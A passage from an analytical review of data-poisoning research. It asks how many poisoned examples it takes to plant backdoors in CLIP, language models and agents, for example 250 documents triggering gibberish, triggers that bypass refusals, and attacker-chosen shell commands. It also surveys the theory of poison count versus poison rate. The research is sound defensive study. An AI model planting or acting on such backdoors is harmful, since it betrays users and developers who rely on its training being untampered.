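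An accidental case hints at what happens in slightly larger datasets. In Conceptual Captions, Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03 percent of the pairs. They suspected that these had acted as a backdoor, and searched two models for a pattern that would make any picture match the caption. The pattern they found worked 92 percent of the time on their own model and 99 percent on a public model trained on CC12M. They don't say how many copies of the cake CC12M contains, so the poison rate there is unknown. Such a search can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor, so the high success rates are less conclusive than they look.

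## Language models: 250 documents from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens

In the CLIP experiments with a fixed poison count, every count tested worked on the small datasets, so the minimum needed there is unknown. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch and found that 100 poisoned documents failed at every dataset size and 250 succeeded at every size. The required count P* therefore stayed between 100 and 250 while the dataset grew more than twentyfold.

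### Seventy-two models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the recommended amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, with three training runs for each dose.

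Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. One reason for choosing this behavior was that it can be measured during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them.

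Each model continued 300 held-out prompts with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and is very high for gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents never succeeded.

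The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion used to train the largest.

### What the two doses say about the exponent

Since P* was above 100 and no higher than 250 at every size, it grew by less than a factor of 2.5 between the smallest and largest datasets. If P* is proportional to N^a, then going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens gives

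21.7^a < 2.5, so a < ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30

By the same reasoning, P* can't have fallen by more than a factor of 2.5, so a is above −0.30. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of runs. Its last column shows how many poisons the larger dataset would need if the attack required a constant rate, given that 100 poisons failed on the smaller one.

| Models compared | Tokens | Growth in data | Upper bound on a | Needed at a constant rate |
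|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million and 13 billion parameters | 12 and 260 billion | 21.7 times | 0.30 | more than 2,170 |
| 600 million and 13 billion parameters | 6 and 260 billion | 43 times | 0.24 | more than 4,300 |
| 600 million parameters only | 6 and 24 billion | 4 times | 0.66 | more than 400 |
| 2 billion parameters only | 20 and 80 billion | 4 times | 0.66 | more than 400 |

In every row 250 poisons were enough, so a constant rate is ruled out for this attack, even among models of the same size. (The paper's abstract describes all the datasets from 6 billion tokens up as the recommended size, but 6 billion is half the recommended amount for the smallest model.)

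This is possible because one dose failed. If every run had used 500 poisons, the results would have been as inconclusive as those of the CLIP runs with 1,500. P* in the smallest dataset could then have been 20, and at a constant rate the largest would have needed only about 430.

P* could still grow with dataset size, because nobody tested doses between 100 and 250. It could have been 101 in the smallest dataset and 249 in the largest. But the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, and with 500 poisons the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout training, which suggests a smaller change.

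### Larger models read more text

The main comparison changes two things at once, because the larger datasets went to larger models. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so a harmful effect of dilution and a helpful effect of model size could have cancelled out. If M is the number of parameters, one way to write this is

P* ∝ N^a · M^(−b)

where b is positive if larger models need fewer poisons. In the main comparison M and N grow by the same factor, so the limit of 0.30 applies to a − b. Only the fixed-size runs limit a by itself, and they allow anything up to 0.66. An exponent of 0.5, for instance, would have raised P* only twofold over those runs.

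The right quantity is a − b if the developer enlarges the model along with the dataset, but it may give a wrong estimate of how many poisons the attacker needs if the developer adds data while keeping the model the same size.

The same runs also loosely bound b. The 600-million-parameter model on double data trained on 24 billion tokens, nearly the same amount as the 20 billion for the 2-billion-parameter model on half data. P* was between 100 and 250 for both, so making the model 3.3 times as large reduced P* by at most a factor of 2.5.

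Separate evidence, from a different backdoor, suggests that larger models are easier to poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison rate. Their attack, which targets AI agents that run commands on a computer, succeeded on 13, 52 and 93 percent of test prompts respectively.

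There is also evidence that dilution matters when model size is fixed. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some texts appeared once and others up to 256 times. They trained models of each size separately on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same insertions. Models trained on the larger dataset memorized the inserted texts less well, and Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

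Both results can be right, even though this one seems to contradict a constant count. Weaker memorization over a fivefold increase in data shows that a is above zero, but not that it is 1, and the fixed-size poisoning runs are compatible with a wide range of values in between.

The tasks also differ. To recite a biography, a model has to retain the details of that one text, which it may have read only a few times. All 250 poisoned documents for the gibberish backdoor are examples of the same simple rule, and any random tokens will do as a response, so the model doesn't have to remember any particular document. I expect such a rule to survive dilution better than a specific passage, but no experiment seems to have tested both in the same models.

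### Clean text before, between and after the poisons

The same 250 poisons are further apart in a larger dataset. A model trains on about 48 million tokens between poisons in a dataset of 12 billion tokens, and about a billion in a dataset of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues studied the effect of such gaps in shorter experiments on Pythia, a public language model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved during training. They resumed training partway through and planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

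One experiment varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent over 300 training steps. Models trained on the same number of poisons had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had trained on more clean text by that point. The rates covered a fiftyfold range, but 300 steps is a tiny part of Pythia's full run of 143,000.

The amount of clean text a model had been trained on beforehand didn't matter much either. Copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps were each trained at the same learning rate on batches made up entirely of poisons. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches.

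The model needed more poisons in total when they made up 50 percent of a batch instead of 10 percent. Souly and colleagues conjecture that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. The model makes one update per batch, so putting more poisons in each batch spreads the same number of poisons over fewer updates.

The four-batch result partly fits it. Four batches of 1,024 examples hold 4,096 poisons but produce only four updates. The number of updates can't be all that counts, though, because those four were enough, while 100 scattered documents failed in the gibberish experiments. (The two backdoors differ, so this comparison is rough.) In a very large dataset, nearly every poison has a batch to itself, so the poison count and the number of poisoned updates are about equal.

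Training on clean text after the poisons weakens the backdoor. Once the success rate had reached nearly 100 percent, training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how the poisons had been mixed in, but three mixtures were too few to show a pattern. In another run, which covered only about 1,000 clean steps, the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the clean steps lowered the success rate by about the same amount. If that held over a whole training run, wider gaps between poisons would weaken the attack only slightly.

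### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage in which a developer trains a finished model on examples of the desired behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

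However, the added examples were all harmless questions. For every poison, the dataset contained exactly one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The poisons therefore made up half of the harmful requests at every dataset size, a weakness this test shares with the step from ImageNet-100 to ImageNet-1k. The experiment didn't test what happens when the number of refusals grows too.

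The German-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo is better in this respect. Its clean examples were questions with English answers, and its poisons were similar questions with a trigger and a German answer, so each added clean example trained the model to answer in English when the trigger was absent. The number of poisons required still stayed between 50 and 90.

Souly and colleagues also used a computer search to find a simple formula for these results. With P poisons among N examples, it was

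attack success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^P)

Solving for the count that gives 80 percent success yields

P* = ln( ln(N/2) / ln 1.25 ) / ln(1/0.9)

which grows with the logarithm of a logarithm of N. From 1,000 to 100,000 examples, P* rises by about 17 percent. As a power law over that range, this would be an exponent of about 0.03. The counts themselves come out at 32 and 37, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiment, probably because the printed 0.9 is rounded, so only the proportional increase is of much use. They also warn that many other formulas would fit the data about as well, which makes this one a poor basis for extrapolation.

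*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 161 fine-tuning runs that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisons, not their share of the data. However, the backdoor needed at least 750 poisons, and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold across the runs.

The number of poisoned examples required stayed nearly constant only when they were spread through the data, as one would expect in a web crawl. When they came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

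### What happens after pretraining

Before releasing a language model, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through a realistic version of this stage, and they list that as a limitation, along with the simplicity of the behaviors they tested. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* also says that the 250-document result doesn't prove an attacker could plant a complicated behavior in such a model. No independent group seems to have repeated the large pretraining runs.

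A small test measured how later training affects the German-switching backdoors. The poisoned models were fine-tuned on German questions with English answers, which directly contradicts the backdoor. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success to below 30 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 reduced it to almost zero for Pythia. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor is unlikely to choose examples that oppose it so directly, so the test probably overstates how easily ordinary training would remove it.

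Hu and colleagues tested this more realistically. After pretraining on poisoned text, their models went through three stages of clean training, which taught them to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and carry out tasks at a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers used a generous measure, counting a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. By this measure, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded for 93 percent of prompts, while the model produced the command in 51 percent of single attempts.

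That result took a poison rate of 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 poisoned documents. The main experiments kept both the rate and the dataset size fixed, so they can't be used to estimate the exponent. A smaller set of runs varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of text. The table gives the results for a rare trigger, measured after all the later training.

| Model | Training text | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
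|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 40 billion tokens | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With another trigger, made of ordinary text, 250 documents also gave 0 percent for all three models.

These runs are too noisy to show whether attack success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the dataset. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate went from 0.6 to 20.8 to 0.8 percent as the dataset grew, which fits neither explanation. Each of those figures comes from a single training run. When the largest model was trained three times with the rare trigger at a 0.1 percent poison rate, the success rate ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent.

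These results suggest that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor. But the documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, against an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. It takes about 2,500 of them to match the amount of text in the earlier 250, and with 2,500 the backdoor never worked on more than 1.4 percent of prompts. So this backdoor needed more poisoned text as well as more documents.

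Possible reasons include the harder behavior and the later clean training. Measuring success before that training wouldn't separate the two, because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives its tasks. How the poisons were written also made a large difference. At the same poison rate, with the ordinary-text trigger and the largest model, one design succeeded on 93 percent of prompts and another on 3 percent.

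### Changing a preference between two brands

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attack without a trigger. They used poison text that favored one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, at poison rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent.

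They varied the rate at several dataset sizes, so some runs happen to contain nearly the same amount of poisoned text even though their rates differ tenfold. The table pairs these runs. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes and rates, and the effects are percentage-point increases over a clean model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens, smaller and larger dataset | Smaller dataset, higher rate | Larger dataset, lower rate |
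|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | +9.5 | +11.1 |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | +16.0 | +11.2 |
| 2.6 million and 2.8 million | +18.6 | +17.6 |
| 6 million and 5.2 million | +20.1 | +18.7 |

The amount of poisoned text predicts the effect fairly well, but the poison rate does not. At a rate of 0.001 percent, for example, the effect rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, whereas it would have stayed level if it depended only on the rate. The last two rows are less informative because the effect levels off at around 20 points. The second row shows a noticeable gap, which could be noise or a modest effect of dilution. Model size again grew with the dataset, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

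This result is in one way more surprising than the gibberish one. Hardly any clean text contains a made-up trigger, but many web pages discuss Boeing and Airbus, and a dataset ten times as large should contain about ten times as many such pages. Those pages apparently did little to counteract the poisons.

Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1 percent rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more likely to end up with a working backdoor. The two studies used different behaviors and mostly different model sizes, and neither explains the disagreement. The disagreement matters for large-scale attacks because an attacker gains little from adding a constant number of poisons during pretraining if later training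 removes their effect.

### Text poisons and image poisons

A poisoned document contains the attacker's desired response. When a model is trained on the trigger followed by gibberish, the loss directly rewards it for predicting gibberish after the trigger. An image-only encoder gets no such direct reward because its loss doesn't specify the attacker's target. CLIP is closer to the language models in this respect.

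The language models trained on each poisoned document about once, so 250 documents gave about 250 exposures, compared with about 130,000 in the 650-image attack on ImageNet-100. But one pass over a document isn't equivalent to one view of an image, because a 1,680-token document gives the model many separate predictions to learn from.

The language models made only one pass over their data, so a larger dataset didn't change how many times they trained on each poisoned document. A constant poison count in language models therefore carries over most naturally to image training where the number of passes doesn't fall as the dataset grows.

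Clean data may also compete with the poisons more directly in image training, through ordinary pictures of the target. In the gibberish experiments, the clean data contained nothing comparable to the trigger or the response. The brand experiment comes closest, since the amount of clean text about the same companies grew with the dataset, but its poisons stated their conclusion in words.

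## Mathematical models in which the count or the rate decides

In most of the language-model experiments, a roughly constant number of poisons was enough. But those models made one pass over their data, and the clean text contained almost nothing like the trigger. A small calculation shows how conditions like these can determine the scaling exponent a. Similarly, the published theorems disagree because they assume different training rules, triggers and clean data, and those assumptions largely determine whether the poison count or the poison rate matters.

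### A model with one weight

The model below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real encoder. The network has one feature, with weight w, that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Only the P poisons contain the trigger. The attacker wants the network to output 1 for them, so the loss on each poison is ½(1 − w)². The backdoor is absent at w = 0 and complete at w = 1.

Training takes T steps with learning rate h, each on a batch of B examples drawn from the N in the dataset. An average batch contains BP/N poisons, and the loss is an average over the batch, so a typical step raises w by

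h · (P/N) · (1 − w)

Clean examples don't move w at all, because their trigger feature is 0. Starting from w = 0, the remaining gap after T small steps is

1 − w = exp(−hPT/N)

One pass over the data takes T = N/B steps. Substituting this makes N cancel:

1 − w = exp(−hP/B)

With h/B = 0.01, 100 poisons give w = 0.63 and 250 give w = 0.92, whether the dataset has a million examples or a billion. Making k passes over the data multiplies the exponent by k, so w then depends on the number of exposures. If the developer instead keeps T fixed as the dataset grows, w depends on P/N, and the attacker needs a constant poison rate.

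For schedules in between, where T grows as N^s, the required count P* grows as N^(1−s). A developer who takes ten times as many steps on a hundred times as much data has s = 0.5, so a is also 0.5. In this model, the exponent depends on the training schedule, not on how clever the attack is.

### Weight decay brings dilution back

Many training recipes use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. A penalty of ½dw² changes the typical step to h[(P/N)(1 − w) − dw]. Long training then settles where the two terms balance:

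w = (P/N) / (P/N + d)

With 250 poisons and d = 0.0001, this limit is 0.71 for a million examples and 0.0025 for a billion. More passes don't help the attacker, because the decay acts on every step and the poisons appear in very few of them.

The table gives the number of poisons needed to reach w = 0.8 in one pass, with h/B = 0.01 as before.

| Dataset size | P* without decay | P* with d = 0.0001 |
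|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 161 | 163 |
| 100,000 | 161 | 177 |
| 1 million | 161 | 413 |
| 10 million | 161 | 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 161 | 400,000 |

Comparing the two smallest datasets in the last column would give an exponent of about 0.04. Extrapolating with that exponent would predict that fewer than 300 poisons are needed at a billion examples, but the number under the model is 400,000. The exponent is close to 0 below a million examples and close to 1 above it, so even a careful measurement over one range can give wrong predictions for the next.

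The bend comes at a million only because of the values chosen for d and h/B, so the table is not a forecast. The model also uses plain gradient descent, whereas Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, which probably favors features that appear rarely.

Clean data can have the same effect as weight decay. Suppose a share q of the examples are clean but happen to contain the trigger feature, and their correct output is 0. The balance is then w = (P/N)/(P/N + q), the same formula with q in place of d. A pattern that occurs naturally in one image in 10,000 would weaken this backdoor as much as the decay in the table does.

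### Theorems in which clean data don't matter

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a result that fits the left-hand column of required counts. They consider a classifier with two labels. The attacker adds a patch to examples of one label and gives them the other label. The patch changes at least one feature that the clean data leave unused, without disturbing the features they use. The learner picks, from a set of classifiers, one with the fewest training errors, and at least one classifier in the set makes none.

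Under these conditions, a sufficient number of poisons is on the order of

(1/ε) · (V + log(1/δ))

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labelings the learner's classifiers can produce. The number of clean examples doesn't appear.

The learner must classify every poison correctly, because it can do so without losing accuracy on the clean data. A classifier that makes no errors on a large enough random sample of triggered inputs will make few errors on new ones, however many other examples the training set contains. In the one-weight model, this corresponds to training without decay until w reaches 1.

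The formula gives a number of poisons that is guaranteed to be enough. This number can be large, though far fewer poisons may work. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has V = 1,001, so 80 percent success with 95 percent confidence takes about 5,000 poisons, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. V tends to grow with model size, so the guarantee weakens if developers enlarge the model along with the dataset. However, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents worked on both small and large language models.

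Manoj and Blum also describe a learner that can detect the attack. If the patch shifts an input by less than the margin between the two classes, and the learner requires that margin while limiting the size of its weights, then no classifier can fit the whole training set once it contains enough poisons. The remaining loss is a sign of the attack. The constant count therefore depends partly on the learner being free to use large weights, much as it does in the one-weight model.

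Peinemann and colleagues reduce the count to one, but the single poison may have to be enormous. For a linear classifier, their attacker draws a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, with the chosen label. The training loss is

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

where f holds the weights, y is the label (1 or −1) and C sets how much the errors count against the penalty on the weights. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything. Let τ bound the cosine between it and every clean example, let R be the largest length a clean example may have, and let n be the number of clean examples. The proof then requires

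r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

For large n, the poison's length must be roughly nτR, because in the worst case all n clean examples push slightly against it. The attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed but has to make them stronger as the dataset grows. With a million examples and τ = 0.01, the poison would have to be about 10,000 times as long as the longest clean example. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so no image file could hold a poison that long.

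If the attacker knows a direction that clean data don't use at all, the requirement drops to r > 1/√C, which doesn't depend on n. This differs from the results in the weight-decay table, even though this loss also penalizes large weights, because the loss adds up the errors instead of averaging them. Dividing it by Cn turns the sum into an average and leaves a penalty with d = 1/(Cn), so the decay gets weaker as the dataset grows. In the one-weight model, setting d = 1/(CN) gives w = P/(P + 1/C), which doesn't depend on N. The exponent could therefore depend on whether a developer lowers the weight decay as the dataset grows, which papers on poisoning rarely discuss.

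The theorem extends to networks with several layers if the layers are very wide and training doesn't move the weights far from their random starting values. In experiments, Peinemann and colleagues found that poisons much shorter than the proof requires still worked. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images sorted into vehicles and animals, the attack succeeded on every test image with a poison no longer than the longest clean image. But the patch added at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which makes it very different from a sticker in the corner of a photograph. They did not study whether a filter would catch the poison.

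### Theorems in which the rate matters

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* models an attacker who poisons each training example with probability ρ, by adding a fixed trigger to it and changing its label to 0. The paper counts an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs are each at most a constant factor times a clean model's error on clean inputs. Success depends on the poison rate, the trigger and the distribution of the clean data.

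As Peinemann and colleagues summarize it, the main part of the bound on triggered error is proportional to r/ρ, where r is the model's average error on the poisoned training distribution and ρ is the share of triggered inputs in that distribution. The error on triggered inputs can't exceed r/ρ, because otherwise those inputs alone would push the average error above r. With an average error of 0.1 percent and a poison rate of 0.5 percent, the backdoor fails on at most 20 percent of triggered inputs. At the same average error and a poison rate of 0.05 percent, the bound is 200 percent, so it no longer limits the error.

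If r were fixed, keeping the bound level would require a constant rate, but r falls as the dataset grows. If r falls as N^(−s) and ρ = P/N, the bound is proportional to N^(1−s)/P, so the count must grow as N^(1−s) to keep the bound level, which gives a = 1 − s. A learner whose error falls as 1/N therefore gives a = 0, and one whose error falls as 1/√N gives a = 0.5. This calculation leaves out the smaller terms of the bound. It also covers only what the theorem can guarantee, and a backdoor may work well even when the theorem guarantees nothing.

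The paper also finds that the most effective trigger points in the direction where the clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can work there. Peinemann and colleagues object that the second result holds only as the dataset becomes infinite, and that the definition of success permits a very large constant factor. An attack could therefore meet the definition and still fail often on any real dataset.

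*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* asks how strong the trigger must be at a given poison rate. Its data form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per label. The attacker moves a fraction π of one cloud by a distance α in the trigger's direction and gives those points the other label. The learner is a single artificial neuron that computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

In the linear version β is 0. The poisons then tilt the weights w by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input is itself displaced by α, so the effect on its score is proportional to πα². In the version with feature learning, u lines up with the trigger and the squared term acts as a detector. Its weight β grows as πα², and the squared displacement of the test input multiplies that by another α², which makes the effect proportional to πα⁴. Holding the effect constant gives

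- α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it

So when poisons are rare, a weaker trigger works on a network that learns features than on one that doesn't. The paper calls this the theoretical counterpart of the finding that 250 documents are enough at any dataset size. The formulas support a weaker claim, because for a trigger of fixed strength, both πα² and πα⁴ stay constant only if the poison rate π does, which means a = 1. If the attacker keeps the count fixed instead, trigger strength has to grow as N^(1/2) without feature learning and as N^(1/4) with it. Going from 127,000 images to a billion, the trigger would have to become about 89 times as strong in the first case and 9 times as strong in the second.

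The one-weight model explains where the linear law comes from. Let the trigger feature have size A instead of 1. With weight decay, the long-run output on a triggered input is

Aw = (P/N)A² / ((P/N)A² + d)

and the combination (P/N)A² is the same as πα². The Gaussian model has no explicit decay, but its clean data vary at random in the trigger's direction. Any weight in that direction adds noise to the clean predictions, and training suppresses it. A patch that clean images never contain would meet less resistance, and the constant-rate conclusion might not apply to it.

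The paper's experiments varied the poison fraction from 1 to 36 percent but always used 10,000 training points, so they don't test the effect of dataset size. For the three image benchmarks, the neuron trained on points drawn from Gaussian clouds fitted to the images, not on the images themselves. Across these fractions, the results matched the predicted slopes of −1/2 and −1/4 well. In a separate comparison of neural networks with and without feature learning, the attacker also did better when the networks learned features.

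### A limit for the best defense

All of these results concern a learner with no defense against poisoning. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given input correctly with reasonable confidence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that with a training set of size N, even the best possible defense can withstand at most N/n poisons, up to a constant factor.

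Intuitively, a learner needs at least n examples to learn the task. If one example in n is poisoned, a typical sample of that size contains a poisoned one, so the learner can't rely on getting a clean sample that is large enough.

The rule has been proved in several simple settings. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn which of k labels goes with each group. Learning this takes on the order of k clean examples, and changing about 1/k of the training set defeats every learner. The rule has also been proved for a setting where every input has its own unrelated label, and for one where the classes are isotropic Gaussian distributions.

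A more general argument uses the total variation distance between two possible worlds, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the distance is 0.001, telling the worlds apart takes on the order of 1,000 examples. An attacker can make a dataset from one world look exactly like a dataset from the other by changing 0.1 percent of it on average, or 1,000 examples in a million. The number of examples needed to tell the worlds apart is therefore inversely related to the share that an attacker must poison to make them look the same.

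Deep Partition Aggregation, a known defense, comes close to the limit. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each poison falls into one part, so it can change only one vote. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a good classifier, a billion examples make 100,000 parts, and an attacker needs roughly 50,000 poisons to overturn a unanimous vote. With the size of each part fixed, the number of parts grows in proportion to N, and so does P*.

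This is consistent with the finding that a few hundred documents can poison an ordinary language model, because the same data could give an exponent near 0 with ordinary training and 1 with this defense. The conjecture also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them, which makes that attacker stronger than someone who posts images on the web.

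The defense has a serious drawback for large encoders, because n is large for them. If a good encoder needs 100 million images, a billion images make only ten parts. Four poisons could then turn a unanimous vote into six against four, and a fifth could tie it. A developer could withstand more poisons by using smaller parts, but every encoder would be worse.

### Poisoning that lowers ordinary performance

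The newest theory, from Halder and colleagues in September 2026, predicts scaling exponents for a different kind of damage: how much poisoning harms a language model on clean text. They measure this harm as Δ, the relative increase in perplexity over a clean model trained in the same way. In their language models, Δ is roughly proportional to a non-integer power of the poison rate ε.

This result is hard to explain if the clean loss is smooth. Near its minimum, a smooth loss is shaped like a bowl with the clean model at the bottom. A small share ε of poison moves the model away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε. The loss rises as the square of that distance, so the increase Δ should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that under smoothness conditions of this kind the power is normally 2 and can never be a fraction, so something in real training must break these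 conditions.

One candidate explanation for the fractional power is heavy-tailed data combined with a cutoff. In heavy-tailed data, rare and extreme examples carry much of the information. A cutoff that shrinks extreme values limits what a poison can do, but also discards some of that information. The best cutoff depends on the poison rate, and this dependence produces the fractional power.

They work this out exactly for a regression model in which every example carries information about just one coordinate, chosen at random. The size U of a clean example's signal has the tail

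Pr(U > t) = t^(−q)

so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps each example's contribution at a level τ, and poisons push their coordinate as hard as the cap allows. The ratio of coordinates to training examples, φ, determines which of two regimes applies.

If φ stays fixed while ε becomes small, each coordinate has only a few clean examples. Most coordinates receive no poison, and the few that do receive one have too little clean data to outweigh it. The excess error is then

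K·τ^(−q) + C·ε·τ²

The first term is the information lost to the cap, and the second is the damage to the coordinates that were hit. The best cap, τ ∝ ε^(−1/(q+2)), makes the two terms about equal and gives an error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

If data become plentiful before ε becomes small, every coordinate has many clean examples and many poisons. The poisons shift every coordinate slightly, by an average of ετ, and the error is proportional to

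(A·τ^(−(q−1)) + B·ε·τ)²

The best cap is now τ ∝ ε^(−1/q), and the error is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

| Tail parameter q | Power of ε, few examples per coordinate | Power of ε, plentiful data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

The powers agree only at q ≈ 1.24. Simulations matched the predictions for q between 1.5 and 4, and at q = 2 the measured power fell from 1 to 0.5 as φ increased.

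If damage scales as a power of the poison rate, cutting the rate by a factor of 10,000 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 when the power is 0.5, by 10,000 when it is 1, and by 100 million when it is 2. Someone who measured the power in one regime and extrapolated into the other could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

These powers are different from a, the exponent of the required count. Within either regime, the same damage takes the same poison rate at any dataset size, so a = 1. This is unsurprising for damage to ordinary performance, which is averaged over all the clean data. A backdoor affects only triggered inputs, so its success may not follow the same rule.

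The regimes are still relevant to a small attack on a huge dataset. The average number of poisons per coordinate is ε/φ, and adding clean data doesn't change it. A few hundred poisons would therefore leave most directions untouched in a network with many more effective directions than poisons, as in the regime with few examples per coordinate. Halder and colleagues expect their language-model law to hold only when ε is at least about as large as φ, so it probably doesn't cover such an attack.

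### The test on language models

For the test, Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poisons were short conversations in which the user's message was one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was random text in one set of runs and a French translation of an English document in the other. They used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do, because a tiny rate would barely change the average quality of the model.

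Damage rose with the poison rate in both sets of runs, roughly as a power law, but the exponent changed during training and with model size. By the end of the planned training, the exponent was higher for larger models, so their damage rose more steeply with the rate. The largest model slightly complicates this comparison because its listed training length is twice the roughly 20 billion tokens given by the stated formula. If the listing is right, that model also trained for relatively longer than the others.

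They connect these runs to the theory by treating training time as the cutoff. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly in flat ones. After total training time t, the sum of the learning rates over all steps, it has covered a share 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature λ. The one-weight model is a special case with curvature P/N in the trigger's direction and training time hT, which again gives w = 1 − exp(−hPT/N). A rare trigger corresponds to a very flat direction, so the network learns it only if training lasts long enough.

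The fractional power then requires very flat directions to be common. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support this, although part of the measured range was numerically unreliable. Halder and colleagues also explicitly assume that training stopped at about the moment when two sources of damage were equal. Their explanation predicts that the power starts near 1, then falls toward 0 in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones. The runs are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

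The researchers also evaluated every poisoned model on poisoned text, which might show how well the models had learned the trigger, but the published scaling plots use only the clean text. The same runs might help estimate P* for a backdoor, at least at high rates.

### Encoders that train without labels

None of these models describes a self-supervised image encoder. In the theorems of Manoj and Blum and of Peinemann and colleagues, and in both rate-based models, the attacker chooses the poison's label, and the training loss directly rewards the network for connecting the trigger to that label. The attacker in SSL-Backdoor cannot supply a label.

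The theorems also assume that the loss is a sum or an average of separate terms, one per example, so adding clean data leaves the term for each poison unchanged. MoCo v2 instead compares every image with thousands of others, so extra clean images change what the encoder learns from each poison. The encoder cannot reach zero training error in the sense that Manoj and Blum require, because random cropping produces new views at every pass.

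The assumption that the feature is unused is easier to accept, since clean photographs rarely contain the patch. But SSL-Backdoor puts the patch on photographs of Rottweilers, whose fur and ears already identify them, and this can change the answer completely.

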